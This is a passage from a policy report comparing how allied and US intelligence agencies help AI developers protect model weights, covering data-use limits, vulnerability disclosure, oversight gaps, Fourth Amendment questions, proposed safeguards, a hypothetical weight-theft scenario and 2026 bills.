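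A company can write a request in minutes, but a fast theft takes only a few hours, and a minister may take longer than that to sign. A developer would do better to get an authorization before anything goes wrong. Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on a specialist blog about Canadian signals intelligence, describes a precedent from 2025, when an authorization covered a body that had no known break-in and faced no specific threat.

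The same post shows how few private organizations get this level of help. Of the five non-federal authorizations in 2025, only one covered non-governmental bodies. It began in 2021 with a single company, apparently as a short-term response to an attack, and covered three bodies by 2025. The government keeps their names secret. In 2024 the commissioner asked whether commercial products would ever protect the original company well enough for CSE to leave. A developer that invites an agency in during a crisis may be unable to manage without it afterwards, and taxpayers may end up paying for the developer's security indefinitely.

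Germany's BSI can also help victims restore their systems if they ask. The law reserves this help mainly for serious cases at public bodies and important companies, but the BSI can help others when the public interest requires it.

Australia is the only one of the five where the law clearly lets the spy agency enter a private network against its owner's wishes. Under Part 3A of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the home affairs minister can have the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) intervene in a critical system during a serious incident if the owner is unwilling or unable to deal with it. The prime minister and defence minister must agree. The Act covers some data centers, so the power might extend to one where an American developer keeps its model weights. There appears to be no public case of ASD using the power. It could protect a model whose owner is careless about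 security, but it could also make foreign developers reluctant to keep their best models in Australia.

### What happens to the company's data

Australia wrote its data rule because companies were sharing less about cyber incidents. According to Cyber Daily, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) had seen a fall in the "frequency and richness" of incident reports from the private sector, which it attributed partly to companies checking what regulation required of them before they shared anything.

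In November 2024 Parliament responded with a "limited use" rule, now in sections 41BA to 41BG of the Intelligence Services Act. ASD may pass on protected information about an incident only for permitted cybersecurity purposes, and the law also restricts what recipients do with it. If a regulator asks about a company, ASD refers the regulator to the company and won't confirm that an incident happened (ASD 2024). Courts can't compel ASD staff to testify about protected information. Courts also can't use the information as evidence against the company, with exceptions for offenses such as giving false information.

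The protection never expires, but it doesn't cover facts that are lawfully public or data that no longer identifies the company. Misuse carries a civil penalty of 60 penalty units, which was A$19,800 when the rule began. This is small compared with the value of a model, but government officers can also face criminal secrecy charges.

It is hard to tell whether the rule has worked. ASD responded to about 11 percent more incidents in the year the rule took effect, but that may be because attacks increased. A better measure would be how soon companies call ASD and how much they tell it.

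The rule also appears to leave ASD's own intelligence staff free to learn from a company's report, since it limits only what ASD tells others, above all regulators. A developer would be fairly safe from a fine based on what it told ASD, but it would have much less assurance that ASD wouldn't use the same logs to choose foreign targets.

British law is more permissive. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows an intelligence service to use information it obtained for one of its functions in any of its others. GCHQ can therefore use a report to the NCSC for foreign intelligence unless another rule or a promise prevents it. In a 2023 agreement with the data protection regulator, the NCSC promised not to give the regulator information about a company it is helping without the company's consent. A bill introduced in November 2025 would require large data centers to report serious incidents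 to a regulator and copy the reports to the NCSC. If the bill has become law, GCHQ will receive some information even from companies that don't trust it.

Canada restricts the data more tightly, but it doesn't build a wall between the two jobs either. CSE may collect information from a private network only if it is necessary to protect designated systems. It may keep information about Canadians only if it couldn't protect those systems without it. In the 2024 case, the Intelligence Commissioner noted further controls:

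- CSE keeps less than 1 percent of what it first collects.
- Staff must pass a test every year before they can see data that nobody has yet assessed, and inspectors can audit every search.
- Unassessed data can't leave CSE, which deletes it automatically after a set period. Lux Ex Umbra gives the period as 12 months.

But the commissioner also recorded that CSE may use the information for other parts of its mandate, including foreign intelligence and cyber operations. An attacker's internet address isn't about a Canadian, so it is the easiest kind of information to reuse.

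Developers might worry more about their trade secrets. Canada's strictest rules protect personal information, which doesn't include training methods or unfixed flaws. The organizations in the 2024 case partly solved this by asking CSE, in their letters, to disguise any personal or proprietary information before sharing it. A developer could make the same request a condition of giving CSE access to its systems.

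Of the five countries, Germany relies most on the victim's consent. When the BSI restores a victim's systems, it generally may share what it learns only if the victim agrees or the information no longer identifies the victim. Exceptions allow sharing with the police and intelligence services in serious cases. Germany's rules are the best starting point for a developer that wants to keep its logs from intelligence services, though the exceptions could cover the kind of attack it fears most.

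### Who decides about software flaws

Britain and Canada have published how they decide whether to report a security flaw or keep it secret. Both include their defensive staff in the decision, while the United States leaves it to a board of many departments.

GCHQ released its process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret in November 2018. *The Equities Process*, by IPCO, the office that oversees British surveillance powers, explains that GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only when there is a clear and overriding benefit to national security. A panel of technical experts reviews the flaw first, followed by a board. A third committee handles the hardest cases. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes part at every stage and that officials review each decision within 12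 months. The final level of review reaches the NCSC's chief executive.

An NCSC official defended this arrangement in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. If the NCSC left GCHQ, he argued, British spies would still look for flaws, but the defenders would see fewer of them and have less say. This is one of the better arguments for joining the two jobs, because it assumes only that colleagues learn more than outsiders, not that spies are eager to share. A law could give an outside agency the same right to see every flaw, but the spies would find that requirement easier to evade.

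The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a technology industry group, welcomed the publication in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* but complained that nearly all the decision-makers came from the intelligence community. Flaws that outsiders report to the NCSC don't go through the process, according to SecurityWeek, so GCHQ doesn't vote on whether to keep them secret.

At CSE, a board with two chairs, one from the Cyber Centre and one from signals intelligence, decides whether to keep a flaw secret. The chairs must agree. If they can't, the case goes to the heads of the two branches and then to the chief of CSE, who runs both branches and has the final say. The defenders can therefore delay a decision to keep a flaw and force senior people to look at it, which NSA's defensive staff have no publicly documented right to do.

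CSE's criteria could also undervalue AI developers. Officials ask whether the government or critical infrastructure relies on the faulty product, and whether it is widely used in Canada. Software for running large models might have only a few dozen serious users and fail both tests, even though it protects some of the world's most valuable files. Canada could fix this by adding the value of what the software protects to the criteria.

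### What they have done for AI developers

There appears to be no public case in which any of the five countries tested a named AI developer's network, vetted its staff or acted against someone who stole from it. Secret help may exist, especially in London, but it can't be used to judge which design works.

The publicly known work is mainly advice and model testing. ASD, the NCSC and Canada's Cyber Centre joined NSA in publishing the 2024 guide on deploying AI systems securely. In March 2026, the Cyber Centre published ten security actions for AI. CSE also reported that it was tracking frontier models and countering their misuse, but it did not name any developer it had helped. ANSSI and the BSI have jointly published design principles for systems built on language models. In France, ANSSI belongs to INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI that the government announced in 2025.

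Britain has done the most testing and made civilians mainly responsible for it. The AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology department, not GCHQ, but the two organizations have close ties. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the institute's predecessor, and both organizations support a government laboratory for AI security research. The civilians who run the tests can therefore ask GCHQ what a real attacker would do.

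In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart published a joint test of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to find the limit of their abilities. In March the NCSC reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt.

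These tests help defenders decide how urgently to act, but they don't make model weights harder to steal. They also show that the United States didn't have to give NSA the leading role in testing. The British institute could lead testing because its government gave it funding and permission to publish, which the American center has lacked.

### What carries over to model weights

Canada's system of separate authorizations would be the most useful one for the United States to copy. It needs no new agency, and it would let developers know which government powers they were agreeing to. An American version could require NSA to get a developer's written request, list the systems it will access, and get separate approval for any foreign operation that follows. These rules would have to be in place before an attack. They should also explicitly cover trade secrets and model weights, because rules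 designed for personal data might not protect either.

Australia's rule limiting regulatory use of reports is worth copying because an American developer that reports a theft may fear the Justice Department as much as it fears NSA. The rule would help with the fear of the Justice Department. To help with the fear of NSA, Congress would have to go further than Australia and restrict what NSA's own spies may do with a report beyond tracing the attacker.

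The French or German separation of cyber defense from spying would be harder for the United States to copy. CISA, like Germany's BSI, already has no spies, but moving NSA's defensive staff there would help only if CISA also got the money to keep them and a firm right to NSA's intelligence.

Allied countries' arrangements matter to American developers even if the United States copies none of them. Developers serve customers from data centers in several countries, so a model that is well protected in Virginia could still leak from Sydney or Frankfurt. Before sending model weights abroad, a developer should find out which agency it would call there, whether that agency needs a minister's signature to act, and who else would see what the developer reports.

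## Who oversees both jobs, and what limits would work

Canada's signals intelligence agency must get an independent commissioner to approve its plan before installing sensors in a private company's network. In the United States, NSA can help an AI developer without approval from anyone outside the executive branch. Congress and the courts mostly oversee operations against foreigners and surveillance that might affect Americans.

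| Activity | Main outside overseers | When they hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| Other military cyber operations | The same committees | At a quarterly briefing |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees, or eight congressional leaders | Usually before it starts |
| Section 702 surveillance | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | When it reviews the rules each year, and when the government reports violations |
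| Help to a willing developer | Congressional committees | No fixed time |

### Operations abroad

Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of war to notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". The term covers operations against a foreign country, its proxies or a foreign terrorist organization, outside openly acknowledged hostilities, that carry a medium or high risk of some kind, such as political retaliation or damage to bystanders. The secretary can also decide to report lower-risk operations of this kind.

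The listed risks include a medium or high "intelligence gain or loss". If Cyber Command disabled a Chinese intelligence server that the NSA had been reading, losing that source could be enough to meet the risk test.

A private Chinese company that copied a model for its own profit might not count as a country or a proxy. Cyber Command could then disable the company's servers without giving notice under section 395, and the committees might not hear of it until the next quarterly briefing. Section 396 partly fills this gap by requiring notice within 48 hours when the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon, whoever the target is.

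Covert action has stricter rules. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can decide first and sign within 48 hours. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) confirms that these rules cover cyber capabilities used for covert action.

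The president normally reports the finding to the intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to eight congressional leaders, but within 180 days must either inform the full committees or explain why access is still limited. The committees can't veto the action, though no agency may spend money on it without a finding.

A finding must also state whether outsiders will take part in a significant way. So if the CIA asked a developer to feed a thief a sabotaged model, Congress should learn that a private company was involved. But the rule doesn't cover government contractors, and many frontier developers are contractors.

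Clandestine military cyber operations do not need a presidential finding, because the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* treats them as traditional military activity. A companion brief from the Congressional Research Service notes that this activity has different oversight. Two operations could therefore have the same effect on the same server, but the one run as a clandestine military operation might need only a general's approval and notice to the defense committees, while the other would need the president's signature and notice to the intelligence committees.

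Neither kind of notice has to reveal how the government found its target. A committee could learn that Cyber Command disabled a server in Malaysia without learning that its address came from a developer that had asked NSA for help.

### Surveillance

The eleven judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court review the rules for Section 702 surveillance each year but don't approve individual foreign targets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a legal blog post that favors renewing the program, reports that more than 99 percent of targeting decisions complied with the rules.

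The court can invite an outside lawyer to argue against the government, and this sometimes changes the result. When the government wanted to use Section 702 to vet people entering the country, an outside lawyer warned that this might expose Americans' identities. NSA now generally reveals an American's identity when answering a vetting request only if this is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking and the information seems to have significant intelligence value. The Volokh Conspiracy suggests this limit may go too far, since the name of a traveler's American accomplice could be very important. When NSA negotiates an agreement with an AI developer, however, nobody has the job of arguing against the government.

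The court's role is also narrow. It doesn't supervise NSA when the agency hacks a foreigner's server abroad under Executive Order 12333, decides to keep a software flaw secret, or tests a company's network with the company's permission.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can investigate more broadly, but it is very weak now. Trump fired its Democratic members in early 2025, leaving one member on a five-seat board. Two of the fired members sued. James (2026) wrote in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the case could affect other agencies too. The members' lawyer told a D.C. Circuit panel in November that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's executive office (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

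Winning that case wouldn't give the board a clear role in protecting AI developers, because its founding law directs it to review actions that protect the country from terrorism. The board's staff could examine a Section 702 search for a developer's name, but would have a harder time justifying a review of NSA's red-team exercises.

### Help that a company accepts

Inspectors general are best placed to examine both jobs. The NSA's inspector general can read the agency's agreement with a developer, check who opened the developer's logs and find out whether an operation abroad used them. But inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine, and presidents can remove them. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17, including the Pentagon's. The secretary of war can also stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general for national security reasons, although the inspector general must then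 tell Congress.

Members of Congress can ask about NSA's help to developers, but no known law requires notice within 48 hours of a new partnership. Oversight is also split among committees. The defense committees hear about military operations, the intelligence committees oversee NSA's spying, and the homeland security committees oversee CISA. Some members sit on more than one committee, but a committee could easily learn about a successful operation without learning about the agreement that made it possible.

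Voluntary help avoids many of the usual checks. No judge reviews an agreement that both sides have accepted, and classification hides it from competitors and customers. A customer who suspects the NSA has read its messages would struggle to sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that fear of secret surveillance isn't enough to bring a case. The company could complain, but it may stay quiet to keep receiving warnings and government contracts.

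In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that government control of AI generally also relies on informal requests, and wants to divide that power among intelligence agencies, civilian agencies, Congress and outside organizations. This would make abuse harder, but a developer that needed to act quickly would have more people to consult.

Trump also removed some internal rules when he issued NSPM-11, which replaced a Biden memorandum. The earlier memorandum came with a framework that banned some national security uses of AI and required agencies to manage the risks of others. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), NSPM-11 has no equivalent framework. Its absence matters if NSA uses AI to analyze a developer's logs, but the old framework only governed how agencies used AI, so it wouldn't have determined who could see those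 logs.

### When a company becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict a company acting for itself. If NSA asked a developer to search its users' conversations and officials were involved enough in the search, courts would treat the developer as the government's agent. The search would then need a warrant or a recognized exception, as it would if officials had carried it out.

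A company can be the government's agent under the Fourth Amendment even if the government doesn't compel it to act. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules on testing railroad workers for drugs and alcohol. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to tests that the rules allowed but didn't require, because the government had removed legal barriers to those tests and made clear that it favored them and wanted access to the results. The Court then found the tests reasonable, so a company can be the government's agent without having done anything unlawful.

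To decide whether a company searched as a government agent, the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, asks whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help law enforcement or serve its own purposes. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo investigated users who were selling child sexual abuse material and shared its findings with the FBI. The court held that Yahoo wasn't a government agent because it had its own business reasons for removing such users.

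Those cases don't involve AI developers or intelligence agencies, but they suggest how courts might treat these searches:

- **The developer looks for distillation and reports what it finds.** This is almost certainly a private search, because the company is protecting its own product.
- **NSA supplies 50 suspicious internet addresses, and the developer checks whether they belong to its customers.** This is probably still private if the developer wants to close the accounts and decides for itself how to search.
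- **NSA asks for every conversation about a foreign missile program.** The developer is probably acting for the government, since it has no security reason of its own to look.
- **The developer runs an NSA-supplied detector on every conversation and forwards the matches.** This is a hard case. The detector might protect the service, but the government's role looks a lot like the one in *Skinner*.

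If a developer's software automatically forwards conversations that nobody has read, an agent might need a warrant to open them. Officials can usually examine what a company has already found in a private search, but they can't go much further without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had looked at.

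The Fourth Amendment wouldn't protect many of the people NSA most wants to find. The Supreme Court has held that the amendment generally doesn't cover searches of foreigners' property abroad. But distillers use false identities, so a search for them will probably catch some Americans. The usual remedy for an illegal search, keeping the evidence out of a criminal trial, is also weak in intelligence work because most intelligence is never used in one.

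A developer's lawyers may therefore worry more about the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars certain communications providers from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers' messages, except in cases such as an emergency, the customer's consent, or a need to protect the provider's own rights or property. It isn't settled whether the act covers all conversations with a chatbot. A court reviews the rules for compelled surveillance under Section 702, so the government can face less oversight when it asks a company to share information voluntarily than when it orders the company to do so.

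### Limits on what the agency sees and does

A developer could write its own limits into an agreement, but Congress would have to pass a law to give every developer the same protection. Limits that an outsider can check deserve the most attention.

**Written consent that the company can withdraw** keeps a request for help from becoming open-ended access. The agreement would list the systems the agency may enter, and the company could check its access records against that list. The main drawback is delay when an intruder moves to an unlisted system, though the company could approve extra access by telephone and confirm it in writing within a day.

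Withdrawal is harder to make effective. Even if the agency deletes its files, its staff will still know how the company's network works. A company that depends on government contracts may also be afraid to withdraw, so the agreement should bar the government from ending those contracts in response. It would still be difficult to prove that a lost contract was retaliation.

**Separation rules** address the risk that information from a company seeking help will be used for spying. The strictest version would keep defensive staff out of foreign operations for a year or more after they leave a developer's network. That would be hard to staff because both jobs need the same scarce skills, and it would weaken one of the best arguments for combining the two jobs.

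Restricting what defenders can share with NSA's spies would have smaller drawbacks. The spies could send defenders anything that might help, but defenders could send back only details of confirmed attackers, such as a server's address. Each transfer back would need a recorded reason, which an inspector could check against the access logs. NSA would lose leads hidden in ordinary customers' data, and the inspector couldn't track information that colleagues shared in conversation.

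**Agencies should be banned from exploiting flaws in software used by a company they are helping** until the maker has released a fix and the company has installed it. This would address the conflict between fixing software and exploiting it. Dated records of NSA's discoveries, like those suggested earlier for the clearinghouse, would show whether it knew of a flaw before its staff entered the company's network. Some foreign operations would be delayed or need another way in.

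**A ban on regulators' use of shared data** addresses a company's fear that asking for help will lead to a fine. Australia already has a version of this rule. Compliance is relatively easy to check, because a regulator that brings a case must normally show its evidence, and the company can ask where it came from. The ban would cause almost no delay. But a careless developer could try to hide its failures from regulators by reporting them to NSA first, so regulators should remain free to get the same facts directly from the company.

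**Equal treatment of competing companies** prevents an agency from warning its favorite contractor before the contractor's rivals. The agency could record when it learned of a threat and when it told each affected developer, and an auditor could look for unexplained gaps. Warning more companies puts sources at more risk. If each recipient has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking a warning, the chance of a leak is 5 percent with one recipient and about 23 percent with five (1 − 0.95⁵).

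### Audits, counts and expiry dates

An outside audit can show whether an agency follows the other limits, but Executive Order 14409 does not provide for one of NSA's model testing. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA Director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. The group proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, while leaving the final decision to government agencies. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access, which would help with equal treatment.

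Using assessors would add time and cost, though a manageable amount according to the proposal. A more serious weakness is that these centers are independent of developers but not of the government. The Pentagon pays for much of their work, and NSA sponsors one of the four centers named in the proposal. The centers could catch technical errors in a test, but auditors from the Government Accountability Office, who work for Congress, could better examine whether NSA had misused a developer's data. Those auditors would need access that intelligence agencies have often been reluctant to give.

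Public counts would let people outside the classified system judge whether the arrangement works. Useful ones include:

- the number of companies helped;
- the median time from finding a threat to warning the company;
- how often defensive staff passed a company's data to spies;
- how many flaws they found, and how many they still hadn't reported.

The published counts of FBI searches are a better model than the yearly total of disclosed software flaws, which leaves out the flaws that agencies kept secret. Detailed counts could identify a company when only a few developers take part, so agencies could publish them a year late or in ranges while giving Congress the exact numbers. Gathering the figures would take staff time but need not delay warnings.

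If an agency's access to a company's systems expires, the agency has to justify renewing it. A one-year agreement would reduce the risk that emergency help becomes permanent, and anyone with access to the systems' records could check whether the agency's accounts stopped working on time. But the agreement might expire in the middle of an investigation, so it should allow a short extension if the company agrees.

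An agency's access should end automatically, because this makes the company safer from misuse. Legal protection for information the company has already shared should be permanent. When a company's legal protection expires, as it repeatedly has under the 2015 information-sharing law, the company has a new reason to withhold information.

### An intruder's server

Suppose NSA testers working inside developer A's network find a program sending model weights to a rented server in Malaysia. The connection has an output cap, so copying the entire 2-terabyte file would take 18.5 days. After six days, the intruder has about 32 percent of it. NSA's hackers enter the server and find files from developers B and C. All three companies use the same login product, which has a flaw that its maker doesn't know about.

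Under current public rules, these people would make the main decisions:

- **Watch:** The NSA Director can decide to keep reading the server. NSA might ask A to leave the connection open so that the intruder doesn't become suspicious.
- **Warn:** The testers would probably tell A, but no public rule requires it. NSA decides how much of its intelligence B and C may see, and the FBI or CISA would probably deliver the warning.
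- **Disrupt:** Cyber Command can propose disabling the server, and the president or an official with delegated authority must approve.

General Rudd leads both NSA and Cyber Command, so he has a major role in all three choices. A can act faster than he can, but only if someone tells it what is happening.

Rudd might reasonably prefer to watch the intruder for a week, which could reveal the intruder's employer and more victims. But if the connection stayed open, the intruder would have about 70 percent of A's file by the end of that week (13 ÷ 18.5). B and C might lose whole models if their connections are faster.

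Under these limits, the testers would have to tell A at once. A could stop the real transfer and send worthless data of the same size, which might keep the intruder from noticing. The defensive staff could give the server's address to NSA's spies, because it belongs to a confirmed attacker, but they couldn't share the rest of A's logs. They would also report the login flaw to its maker, and NSA couldn't use the flaw elsewhere until the fix was in place.

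B and C would get their warnings at the same time, without A's name. If both closed their connections that day, the intruder might abandon the server, and NSA could lose the trail, so it would make sense to allow a short delay in the warnings. An official who doesn't pursue foreign targets, such as the National Cyber Director, could approve the delay if the intruder had no chance of finishing the theft in the meantime.

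On a connection as slow as A's, a 48-hour delay would let the thief copy another 11 percent of the file. On one that can move the whole file in 4.4 hours, even a short delay could let the thief finish copying it. NSA's technical staff would have to estimate the speed and might be wrong, so the official should refuse a delay when the speed is unknown.

Rudd could still recommend disabling the server afterwards. If the intruder worked for Chinese intelligence and the operation carried a medium risk of retaliation, Congress would get notice within 48 hours. Under these limits, the same officials would still decide whether to attack, but A could protect its weights before they decided.

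### The bills of 2026

None of the main AI bills of 2026 appears to have become law. Any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 16 June 2026) goes furthest in protecting what companies share. The bill would give the Commerce Department's testing center a legal basis and authorize $20 million a year for it, twice its current budget. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, among the bill's supporters.

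Developers could choose whether to have their models tested. The center would need their consent to publish information they provided, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. The center would also have to publish its definition of the models it covers, whereas NSA's threshold is classified. The secretary of commerce would report to Congress every year.

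But the bill doesn't stop an intelligence agency from using shared information to choose foreign targets. It also has no separation rule or stated right to withdraw. The whole section, including its confidentiality rules, would expire after five years. The bill has no clause to keep protecting information companies shared before then, though Congress could add one in a single sentence.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated 22 July, relies more on outside audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as one part of their earlier Great American AI Act draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Large developers would have to publish a plan that covers how they protect their weights and respond to a theft. They would also have to pay an outside auditor each year to check that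 they follow the plan. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, apart from payment for the audit.

For the largest developers, licensed organizations that prove their independence from the AI industry would also assess whether the plan is good enough. These audits could show whether a company needs help, but they would not cover the agencies that provide it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

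The American AI Security Act would make cooperation mandatory instead of voluntary. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced the bill on 18 September and introduced it with Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican, on 10 November. It went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans.

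NSA would have 30 days for its review, and possibly 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, which is a useful limit on delay. MeriTalk mentions no limit on what NSA could do with the models or the information.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good reason to involve NSA, but it doesn't justify letting the same agency test a model, delay its release, help protect its weights and use what it learns against foreign targets, all without a separation rule. If Congress makes access mandatory, developers could no longer protect themselves by refusing, so the law would have to include the limits a careful company would otherwise have negotiated.
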